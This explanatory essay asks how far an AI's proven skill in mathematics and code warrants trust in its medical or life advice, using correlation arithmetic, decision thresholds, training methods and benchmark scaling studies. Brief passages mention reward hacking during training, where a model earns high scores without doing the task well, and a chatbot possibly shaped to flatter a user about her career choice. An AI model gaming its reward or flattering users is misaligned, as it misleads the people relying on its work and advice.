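# Whether correlated AI capabilities across domains make cross-domain trust partly warranted

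## What it means to trust an AI in one field because it did well in another

Trust transfer means relying more on an AI system in one field because it did well in another. Suppose a programmer uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Over a few months, it solves competition mathematics problems that she could not solve herself and finds a fault in her code that had already taken up a week of her time. She then asks it which of two drugs offered by a cardiologist her father should take, whether interest rates will fall before her mortgage comes up for renewal, and whether she should leave her job for a start-up. The replies are as fluent and orderly as the mathematics was, and she gives them more weight than she would have before she saw it.

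Some of that extra weight may be justified and some mistaken, and the proportions may differ from question to question. By the renewal date, she will know whether interest rates fell. A clinical trial can show which drug works better in patients like her father, but not what would have happened to him on the other one. The career question has no *answer key*, meaning an agreed way to check whether a response is right, because she will live through only one of the two careers. This makes advice on such questions *unverifiable*.

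The idea of trust transfer comes from research on marketing and e-commerce, where it describes how people rely on their trust in a brand, an institution or a familiar technology when they meet a new one (*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025). In the programmer's case, the system stays the same and the task changes. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of transfer with 32 people who watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) extended this work to general-purpose AI systems. Its opening example is a student who has an AI correct the grammar of an essay and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. In both experiments, people's beliefs carried over from one task to another.

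It helps to check that the same system is at work in both fields. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out in April that OpenAI's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people assumed. A user who trusted voice mode because the company's coding tool had done well was trusting a different model under the same brand.

### Warranted trust

Trust is *warranted* when a person's reliance matches how often the system is right in the field where she uses it. If the chatbot picks the better drug in seven cases out of ten, the programmer should rely on it as much as she would on any source with that record, rather than accept every answer or reject them all. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its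 perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from whatever cues they have, and either can exist without the other.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter test. It counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability would change the trust. The paper's example is a model with a polished interface. Polish and accuracy tend to go together because developers with large budgets can afford both, but a user who trusts the model for its polish would still trust it if its accuracy collapsed.

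Trust in a model's medical advice based on its mathematics passes this test only in part. If a fault damaged the model's reasoning in general, the programmer would see its mathematics get worse, and her trust in its medical advice would rightly fall. If the fault affected only what the model had learnt about drugs, she would notice nothing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this: trust can be appropriate to a system's ability without being warranted in the causal sense. A user with a decision to make cares mainly about whether her trust matches the system's ability, but the causal test shows her where a match that holds today could fail without her noticing.

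People want to know whether an adviser is honest and on their side, as well as whether it is competent. Everett and colleagues call trust in competence performance trust and trust in honesty and good intentions moral trust, and they note that a highly capable system can still be deceptive. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), people choosing whether to hand a task to a simulated robot considered its apparent intentions as well as its abilities. Soh and colleagues set intentions aside by assuming that their robots did not deceive.

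Good mathematics is much weaker evidence of honesty than of competence. A false proof fails when someone checks it, so the programmer never had to depend on the chatbot's candour while it was doing mathematics. With the career question she does. Training might have shaped the chatbot to please her, in which case it would praise the start-up whatever the start-up's prospects, and the solved equations would give her almost no reason to think otherwise. (Some philosophers, Everett and colleagues report, hold that nobody can trust a machine at all, only rely on it, since real trust needs a party capable of goodwill. The question about competence survives either way, because a person can match her reliance to a rate of correct answers whatever she calls it.)

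### Ranking, level and single answer

The programmer could draw three separate conclusions about medicine from the chatbot's success in mathematics. The *ranking inference* is that it gives better medical answers than a rival that is worse at mathematics. The *level inference* is that it is good enough at medicine for her to act on its advice. The *single-answer inference* is that what it has just told her about her father's two drugs is right.

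One model can be better than another at both mathematics and medicine without being good enough at medicine to trust. Suppose the model that is better at mathematics picks the right treatment 60% of the time and the other 50%. Neither is fit to choose a heart drug. Both models might also be excellent at medicine, with the one that is weaker at mathematics slightly ahead.

To judge a model's level of ability, a user has to specify the task and a standard for success. In *Trust in AI* (2022), she does this by writing a "trust contract", which names the tasks, the kind of cases the model will face and the rule for what counts as success. She then estimates how likely the model is to succeed, using whatever evidence she has of its behaviour. That evidence could include its results on competition problems. But she also has to specify in the contract which patients she has in mind and what error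 rate she would accept, and a comparison between two chatbots provides neither.

High average accuracy does not show that a particular answer is right. A model that is right 95% of the time gives one wrong answer in twenty, and the average does not show which one. Errors may also be concentrated in one group. If most of them concern patients with kidney disease, the 95% figure does not apply to those patients. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes the reverse case, a model that scores 50% on a two-way choice, no better than guessing, but errs in a pattern that an explanation can reveal. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might be reliable for some groups of applicants and unreliable for others. Someone who knows the pattern can rely on the model for the first groups despite its low average accuracy.

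### How tests describe a model

Most of the public evidence about what models can do comes from *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the replies, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. One widely used example, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, covers 57 subjects, among them mathematics, literature, law and business. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the score of a model $f$ as

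$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the model's reply to question $x$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and $p(x)$ is the weight of that question in the test. Outside the test, people choose the questions. The fixed weights $p(x)$ then give way to $h(x|f)$, the frequency with which people put question $x$ to this particular model, and that depends on what they believe it can do.

A model that does better on tests can still give its users more wrong answers if they misjudge where its ability stops. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that answers only arithmetic correctly, and another that answers arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. The second does at least as well as the first on any fixed test. Someone who sees the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. Someone who takes the second for a good all-round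 mathematician asks it all three kinds of question, and if these come up equally often, a third of the answers are wrong. Many uses have no benchmark at all; Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails.

The second model in that example is *jagged*, meaning that its reliability differs greatly between tasks that look similar to people. A student who has mastered multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, so the gap would surprise a user.

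*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. This is a different property from accuracy: a model that puts every toss of a fair coin at 50% is perfectly calibrated and no help to a gambler. It bears on the single-answer inference, because reliable statements of confidence give a user one way to sort the answers she can lean on from those she should check. Still, a model could be well calibrated on mathematics and overconfident about drugs, so calibration is itself one of the things that may fail to transfer. (Writers on trust also speak of "calibrated trust", by which they mean that the user's trust fits the system. That is a fact about the user.)

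### Why mathematics and code

People most often see AI demonstrate skill in mathematics and code. One reason is that anyone can check the results, by comparing an answer with the known solution or seeing whether a program runs. The other is that developers can use the same checks to train the model.

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning: the model produces replies, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *verifiable-reward training* (RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) an automatic check supplies the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name. For a school mathematics problem the procedure there extracts the final number from each reply and compares it with the known answer. A match earns a reward of 10 and anything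 else earns nothing. Training then maximises the expected value of

$$v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right],$$

where $v$ is the reward for reply $y$ to problem $x$, and the KL term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has drifted from the one it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The Tulu team used about 30,000 prompts in all, some of them mathematics problems and the rest instructions whose fulfilment a program can confirm.

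The usual check for code is a set of tests, which run the program on given inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a correct program must pass the public tests, but an incorrect one can pass them too.

No program can compute a score for advice about leaving a job, so for such tasks developers use a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human preferences between replies and then scores whole responses without an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines a reward model with rule-based scoring. Its developers used only rules for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, each judged four times by another language model instead of by people. They kept reward models away from the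 reasoning problems because they had seen *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task well. For the same reason, they used the preference scores only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the general explanation that a checker gives the same reply the same score every time and flattery can't change it, whereas a reward model is an approximation whose flaws training can exploit. A rubric falls between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a scoring method from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in which a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list and the verdicts add up to a reward. The criteria make the scoring more definite, but the judge can be wrong about whether a response meets them, and the paper notes that agreement with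 a stronger judge does not establish the truth.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2025 note, reproduced in Willison (2025), that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. In April 2026 he gave two reasons for the rapid gains in coding. The first is that tests supply an explicit reward, while writing is much harder to judge. The second is that business customers pay for code, so developers put most of their people on it. The programmer's evidence therefore comes from a slanted sample. She saw the model at its best partly because its developers could train it on the things she could check.

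### General ability or trained skill

There is a reasonable case for treating that success as a sign of general ability. Solving a hard problem and making a diagnosis both take long chains of steps, and both require noticing a mistake and trying another route. Training on checkable problems seems to produce these habits. DeepSeek's first version, trained only with rule-based rewards, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and its developers saw it begin to check and revise its own work without being told to. It also did very well on graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Benchmark scores in different fields also tend to rise together. People judge one another this way with fair success, as when they expect a good physicist to be able to do arithmetic.

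The rival view is that success reflects what developers trained and measured. DeepSeek's rule-trained version also supports this view, because its performance in writing and open-domain questions stayed limited until the developers added other data and rewards. Its science results came from questions with definite answers. In *Tulu 3*, verifiable-reward training raised the smallest model's score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, but its average across all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell slightly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) holds that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and that subjective tasks still need human preferences. In a review of 2025 quoted by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy wrote that models "spike" in ability near the verifiable domains and are jagged overall.

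These views are compatible up to a point, since a model could have a broad common ability with trained peaks on top of it. They differ on what to believe about a field that nobody has tested. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset her beliefs about a system when she starts a new task, because its accuracy may differ there. That is right only if success at the old task carries no information about the new one. If the two abilities share a cause, resetting discards evidence, and if they don't, carrying the belief over relies on evidence she doesn't have. The programmer is probably somewhere between these cases, and she needs to estimate how much the system's success in mathematics should change her opinion of its medical advice.

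## How much one proven skill should raise confidence in another

The programmer's problem has the same form as that of an admissions officer who knows a student's reading mark is high and wants to guess her mathematics mark. A good guess depends on how closely the two marks go together across many students. Similarly, for a chatbot that is strong in mathematics but whose medical skill is unknown, a good guess depends on how closely the two skills go together across other AI models.

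### Two correlated abilities

Let $x$ be a model's ability in mathematics and $y$ its ability in medicine. We can put both on one scale by *standardising* them. For each subject, this means subtracting the average score in some population of models from each model's score, then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. An average model then scores 0, and a model that scores 2 is two standard deviations above average. If the scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 16% of models score above 1 and about 2% score above 2.

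For standardised scores, the *correlation* $r$ is the average of the product $xy$ over the population. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when models that are above average at mathematics also tend to be above average at medicine.

Suppose someone predicts $y$ as some multiple $b$ of $x$. Her average squared error is

$$E[(y-bx)^2]=E[y^2]-2b\,E[xy]+b^2E[x^2]=1-2br+b^2,$$

because a standardised score has an average square of 1. The error is smallest when $b=r$, and there it equals $1-r^2$. So the best straight-line prediction is

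$$\text{expected standing in medicine}=r\,x,\qquad \text{remaining spread}=\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The factor $r$, called the *transfer coefficient*, is how far a belief about the second field should move when performance in the first is one standard deviation better. Biswas and colleagues' rational user resets her beliefs when the task changes, which amounts to setting $r$ to zero.

*Joint Normal Distributions*, a chapter of an online probability course, has an exercise on two school tests. Mathematics scores average 640 with a standard deviation of 80, reading scores average 610 with a standard deviation of 70, and the correlation is 0.7. A student who scores 700 in reading is 1.29 standard deviations above average. Her expected mathematics score is $0.7\times1.29=0.9$ standard deviations above average, which is 712. This is closer to the average than her reading score, a pattern known as regression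 to the mean. It happens because some of what raised her reading score, such as a good day or a childhood full of books, doesn't help her in mathematics.

Even with a correlation of 0.7, knowing the first ability narrows the spread of likely values for the second by only 29%, to 0.71 of its original size. With $r=0.3$, the spread narrows by 5%, to 0.95.

To turn this into probabilities, one more assumption is needed. If the two abilities are jointly normal, then among models with the same standing in mathematics the medical standings also follow a normal distribution, with the mean and spread above, as Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* derives. Take a model two standard deviations above average at mathematics:

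| Correlation | Expected standing in medicine | Remaining spread | Chance of being more than 1 above average | Chance of being more than 2 above | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 34% | 7% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 71% | 20% | 2.5% |

Even with the higher correlation, a model that is outstanding at mathematics will fall short of that standard in medicine four times out of five, but it is very unlikely to be worse than average there. The higher correlation is realistic for written tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70 if the scores are jointly normal.

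The programmer can only estimate the model's mathematical ability from a few months of problems, and she probably remembers the impressive ones best. Suppose her impression correlates at 0.8 with the model's true mathematical ability, and its errors are unrelated to the model's medical ability. Then her impression correlates with the model's medical ability at $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, where 0.7 is the correlation between the two abilities. If her impression is two standard deviations above average, the model's expected medical ability is about 1.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.4 if she had measured its mathematical ability perfectly.

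She also has to ask which models count as the population. A chatbot that solves competition problems is far above the average of all released language models. But if every leading model can now solve the same problems, that skill gives her no reason to prefer this one to its current rivals for medicine. The correlation also depends on the population, and it is usually weaker among models of similar ability (*range restriction*).

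The normal assumption can also fail. *Joint Normal Distributions* includes a construction in which a coin toss decides whether the second score equals the first or its negative. If AI models followed this pattern, half would be as far above or below average in medicine as in mathematics, and the other half would be equally far on the opposite side. The correlation would be zero, so the rule would predict average medical skill for a model two standard deviations above average in mathematics. Every such model would actually be two standard deviations above or below average in medicine. Real models presumably don't behave like this, but the example shows that a single correlation can hide a split between models that carry a skill over and models that don't.

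### Better than a rival

The same rule applies to ranking two models. If one model leads another by $d$ standard deviations in mathematics, its expected lead in medicine is $rd$. The standard deviation around that expected lead is $\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$, larger than for a single model because both models' medical abilities are uncertain. A model that leads by one standard deviation in mathematics is also better at medicine about 76% of the time if $r=0.7$ and 59% of the time if $r=0.3$. If the lead is only 0.2 standard deviations, these probabilities fall to 56% and 52%, little better than chance.

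These odds are modest, but they are enough for choosing between two chatbots that cost the same. If the programmer has nothing else to go on, she should ask the one that is better at mathematics, even if the chance that it is also better at medicine is only 52%.

### Good enough to use

Suppose five models score 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92% on one test and, in the same order, 38, 40, 39, 41 and 42% on another. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 0.9, so the first set of scores predicts the models' order on the second almost perfectly. But the models average 90% on the first test and 40% on the second, which would be worse than random guessing if the questions were yes-or-no. Adding 50 points to every score on the second test would leave the correlation at 0.9, because calculating a correlation subtracts each test's average.

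To get a level back, the user has to undo the standardising:

$$\text{expected accuracy in medicine}=\mu+r\,\sigma\,x,$$

where $\mu$ is the average model's accuracy on medical questions like hers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across models. Suppose that $\mu$ is 55%, $\sigma$ is 10 points and $r$ is 0.7. A model two standard deviations up in mathematics then has an expected accuracy of 69%, give or take 7 points. If $\mu$ were 30%, the same model would have an expected accuracy of 44%. Mathematics supplies only $x$. The other three numbers have to come from somebody who has tested models on medicine, so evidence from one field can refine an estimate of the level in another but can't produce one from nothing.

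Image-recognition models have tended to keep their ranking from one dataset to another, but not their accuracy. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared these models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that models which did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets.

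There is less reason to be confident even about how language models rank against each other. Outsiders don't control a model's training text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it had "crammed better for the test". According to the essay, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking.

Even if the programmer has a medical benchmark score for her chatbot, that score isn't the probability of getting good advice. The percentage depends on how hard the questions are, and examiners who want to separate strong models choose hard ones. A model that gets 40% of those questions right might handle nine in ten ordinary queries correctly. A model might also do well on an exam that states every relevant fact but badly with a worried daughter who leaves out her father's kidney trouble. Equal gains in score don't necessarily reflect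 equal gains in quality either. Going from 40% to 50% may take a larger gain in medical knowledge than going from 80% to 90%, or a smaller one, and the scores alone don't show which.

Using a benchmark as an intermediate step also weakens the ranking. Suppose mathematics scores correlate at 0.7 with medical exam scores, and medical exam scores correlate at 0.7 with the quality of advice to real patients. If mathematics scores are related to advice quality only through what the exam measures, the correlation between them is $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The two correlations therefore don't guarantee a positive correlation between mathematics scores and advice quality, so evaluators need to measure the quality of the advice directly.

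### Which answers are right

A correlation across models uses one score per model in each field, so it can't distinguish a model that has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly from one that always gets the same 80% of the questions right and always misses the rest.

The model's level gives the programmer a starting probability. If she knows only that this is a medical question and that the model gets 69% of such questions right, this answer has a 69% chance of being right. To improve on that estimate, she needs information about this particular answer, such as whether a pharmacist agrees or whether her father's case is unusual.

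Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two parts of the problem. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and draws the best conclusions from it.

Suppose the programmer and the chatbot disagree on 100 medical questions with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right each time, and the chatbot is right on 70. If she can't tell the questions apart, she should follow the chatbot on all 100. But suppose she can see that 60 are routine and 40 are unusual, and knows that the chatbot is right on 54 of the routine questions but only 16 of the unusual ones. Then she should follow the chatbot on the routine questions and keep her own view on the unusual ones, which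 gets $54+24=78$ right instead of 70.

A person who followed the chatbot on 60 questions picked at random would have exactly the ideal reliance level but would get only about 54 right, compared with 70 if she always followed it. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall *discrimination loss*, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. They call the loss from following it too often or too seldom *reliance loss*. Evidence from mathematics can shift her estimate of the 70, but it doesn't show the split between 54 and 16.

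### When the chance is high enough to act

A probability of 69% may be plenty or far too little, depending on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is right, $B$ the gain from following it if it is right, and $C$ the loss from following it if it is wrong, both compared with what she would have done without the advice. Following it pays on average when $pB-(1-p)C>0$, which rearranges to

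$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The rule is well known in the theory of medical decisions. Pauker and Kassirer developed it in the 1970s to find how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as the same expression, $1/(1+B/H)$, with $H$ for harm. They add that doctors have not widely used the rule, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. The same rule appears in work on grading AI models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. With $t$ at 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

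The programmer has a blocked nose, and the chatbot recommends a £4 saline spray. Relief would be worth £40 to her, a net gain of £36. Buying the spray is worthwhile if its chance of working is above $4/(36+4)=10\%$, so she should buy it on almost any source's recommendation.

Her father's choice of heart drug requires much more confidence in the chatbot. The cardiologist leans towards one drug and the chatbot recommends the other. If the chatbot is right, switching to its choice spares him a year of tiredness. If it is wrong, he risks a serious bleed, which he counts as nineteen times as bad as the tiredness. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the chatbot is more than $19/20=95\%$ likely to be right.

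Before the programmer saw the chatbot do any mathematics, her best estimate of its accuracy on medical questions was 55%, the average model's accuracy. Now it is 69%. This doesn't change what she should do about the spray or the heart drug, because both figures are far above the spray's threshold of 10% and far below the heart drug's threshold of 95%. It would change what she should do if the threshold were between 55% and 69%. Suppose the chatbot blames her sore knee on her shoes and recommends insoles that cost £60 and would leave her £40 better off if it is right. She should buy them only if the chatbot is more than 60% likely to be right, so she should buy them at 69% but not at 55%.

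She could also check first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, described two thresholds for this kind of choice. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further testing above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Suppose a pharmacist who is always right could tell her for £6 whether the insoles would help. Checking beats doing nothing once $p$ exceeds $6/40=15\%$, and it beats buying straight away until $p$ reaches $1-6/60=90\%$. At 69% she should ask the pharmacist. Cheaper checks widen the range in which she should check the chatbot's advice rather than trust or ignore it, and within that range a better mathematics record would not change her best choice.

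The rule takes $B$ and $C$ as given, but they depend on the person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the disease. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a blood clot has a threshold twice as high as one who minds them equally. A chatbot that knew every trial of the two heart drugs could still give the wrong advice if it didn't know which of these patients it was advising.

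The rule also assumes that the stakes don't change with the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how the rule goes wrong in medicine when the event that defines the disease is also the event that treatment should prevent, because that event is counted twice. Chatbot advice could break the assumption if its mistakes cluster in rare and dangerous conditions. A mistake would then do more harm than the typical $C$, and a threshold worked out from typical stakes would be too low.

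### The warranted update and the error

The *warranted update* is the change in confidence that this reasoning supports, and the *error* is the actual change minus the warranted one. In the running example, the warranted update is 14 points, from 55% to 69%. A user whose confidence jumps to 90% has made an error of +21 points. She will act on advice when the threshold is between 69% and 90%, which will leave her worse off on average. A user who says that mathematics has nothing to do with medicine and stays at 55% has made an error of −14 points, and she passes up good advice when the threshold is between 55% and 69%. Neither error does any harm in the case of the spray or the heart drug.

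Kahneman and Tversky found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people's numerical predictions are as extreme as the impressions they are based on, even when a weak correlation should pull the predictions towards the average. Someone who did this with the chatbot would in effect set $r$ to 1. She would put its medical accuracy at 75% when the evidence supports 69%, or only 61% if the true correlation were 0.3.

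A person can change their confidence by far the wrong amount and still end up at the right level. A sceptic who moves from 30% to 69% has raised her confidence by 25 points more than she should have, but she now holds the same belief as the ideal user. The next time she makes this kind of inference, she may end up with the wrong belief. So measuring people's confidence after they have seen an AI succeed doesn't show how much of it they transferred, unless someone also measured it before.

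Each of the three inferences warrants its own change in confidence. The programmer might rightly conclude that this chatbot is a little more likely than its rival to be good at medicine, yet overestimate how good it is by 20 points and not know which of its answers to doubt.

Most experiments on reliance don't use this standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of them and describes the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, a person who accepts advice with a 95% chance of being right has over-relied if it turns out to be wrong.

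Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition of following an AI too much can lead to a contradiction. In several experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet when the experimenters counted individual mistakes, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as following it too much. Judging each decision by the probabilities available at the time avoids the contradiction.

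Asking people how much they trust a system is no substitute either. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may trust an AI highly because it agrees with her, or distrust it but have to use it anyway.

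## Evidence that model capabilities rise together across benchmarks

Estimating a transfer coefficient requires testing many models on many benchmarks and measuring how the scores vary together. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some researchers report correlations between pairs of columns. Others look for a few numbers per model from which they can rebuild the whole table. If one number per model is nearly enough, a model's mathematics score predicts its scores on the other benchmarks well.

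### Five models and three benchmarks

The usual method for finding those few numbers is *principal component analysis* (PCA). A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

The scores below, rounded to whole percentages, come from data that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. MMLU is the Massive Multitask Language Understanding test. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The last two columns are the output of the analysis.

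| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 27 | 61 | 5 | −39.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44 | 78 | 13 | −16.9 | −6.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 55 | 76 | 48 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 70 | 87 | 30 | 15.1 | −10.1 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77 | 86 | 45 | 29.1 | −1.5 |

The analysis starts by subtracting each benchmark's average (54.6, 77.6 and 28.2) from the scores in its column. It then finds the three weights that make the weighted sum of these differences vary as much as possible across the models, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.703 for MMLU, 0.331 for HellaSwag and 0.629 for HumanEval. Llama-2 70B is 15.4, 9.4 and 1.8 points above the three averages, so its first component is

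$$0.703\times15.4+0.331\times9.4+0.629\times1.8=15.1.$$

The squares of all fifteen differences in the table add up to 3,497. The squares of the five first-component values add up to 3,069, so the first component captures 88% of the variation. Its weights are all positive, so models that do well on every benchmark score high on it.

The second component comes from applying the same procedure to the variation the first leaves unexplained. Its weights are −0.467, −0.452 and 0.760, so it is high for models that are better at programming than their other scores would suggest. It explains another 11% of the variation, leaving about 1%.

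Multiplying a model's components by the weights and adding back the averages gives estimates of its scores. CodeLlama, which was trained heavily on code, has a first component of 12.2. That component alone predicts 63% on MMLU, 82% on HellaSwag and 36% on HumanEval, while the actual scores are 55%, 76% and 48%. Adding the second component changes the predictions to 56%, 75% and 48%.

Although one component accounts for 88% of the variation in the table, CodeLlama ranks first of the five models in coding but only third on MMLU. Someone who had seen only its code would have overestimated its general knowledge.

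### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues ran this analysis on 77 base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, science questions, common sense (two tests), school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three captured about 97% of the variation.

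PCA always produces a first component, so the share of variation it captures is what matters. If the eight benchmarks were unrelated and equally spread out, the first component would capture an eighth of the variation, or 12.5%. If they were equally spread out but every pair had the same correlation $r$, it would capture $(1+7r)/8$, so a share of 80% would imply a correlation of 0.77. This conversion is rough because real benchmarks differ in both spread and correlation. Ruan and colleagues also left the scores unscaled, as in the small table, so benchmarks with a wide spread counted for more.

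Ruan and colleagues wanted the components in order to make predictions. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, usually *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations. They estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For Llama-2 7B, that is $6\times7\times10^9\times2\times10^{12}=8.4\times10^{22}$ operations.

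Researchers normally fit a scaling law to a single family, which gives them three to five models to work with, and the result doesn't carry over to other families. By these estimates, BLOOM, a large multilingual model, took 17 times as much compute as Microsoft's small model Phi-2, yet it scored 31% on MMLU and Phi-2 scored 58%. (Part of Phi-2's advantage is an accounting matter, since the estimate leaves out the compute that other models used to write some of its training text.)

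An *observational scaling law* puts a step between compute and scores. It uses models that already exist, so nobody has to train new ones. For a model $m$ in family $f$, it assumes that

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad B_{i,m}\approx\gamma_i^{\top}S_m,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m)\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha.$$

Here $S_m$ is a short list of the model's capabilities, in practice its first three principal components. In the left equation, $C_m$ is compute, and each capability rises by a fixed amount whenever compute doubles. Each model family has its own rate of increase, $\theta_f$, and starting point, $\nu_f$. The middle equation gives the model's error on standard benchmark $i$ as a weighted sum of its capabilities, the step used to reconstruct CodeLlama's scores.

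The equation on the right predicts $E_m$, the error on another task, from the same capabilities. The function $\sigma^{-1}(E)=\ln\frac{E}{1-E}$ is the log odds of a mistake. Using it keeps predicted errors between 0 and 1 and makes accuracy follow an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for weak and very strong models and steep in between. Each task has its own weights $\beta$ and constant $\alpha$, which researchers estimate from models that have already attempted the task.

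The model family $f$ appears only in the first equation. It determines how much compute a model needs to reach a given set of capabilities, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the new task, whoever trained them. If so, a model's scores on standard tests are enough to predict its score on a task it has never been given. The prediction doesn't require knowing how much compute was used in training, so it also works for models like GPT-4, for which OpenAI has not published that figure.

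To test the first equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first component against the logarithm of compute within each family whose models had comparable training. The line explained more than 90% of the variation. The fit was weaker for the later components.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on models that had not been used to fit it. They fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. They chose tasks that other researchers had called *emergent*, because models appear to fail at them completely up to some size and then suddenly succeed. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. With 77 models instead of a handful, scores followed smooth S-curves rather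 than jumping suddenly. Data from models that scored only slightly above chance often sufficed to predict where scores would rise, and the predictions were much better than those from compute alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they excluded school mathematics from the standard benchmarks, since it would have made the prediction too easy.

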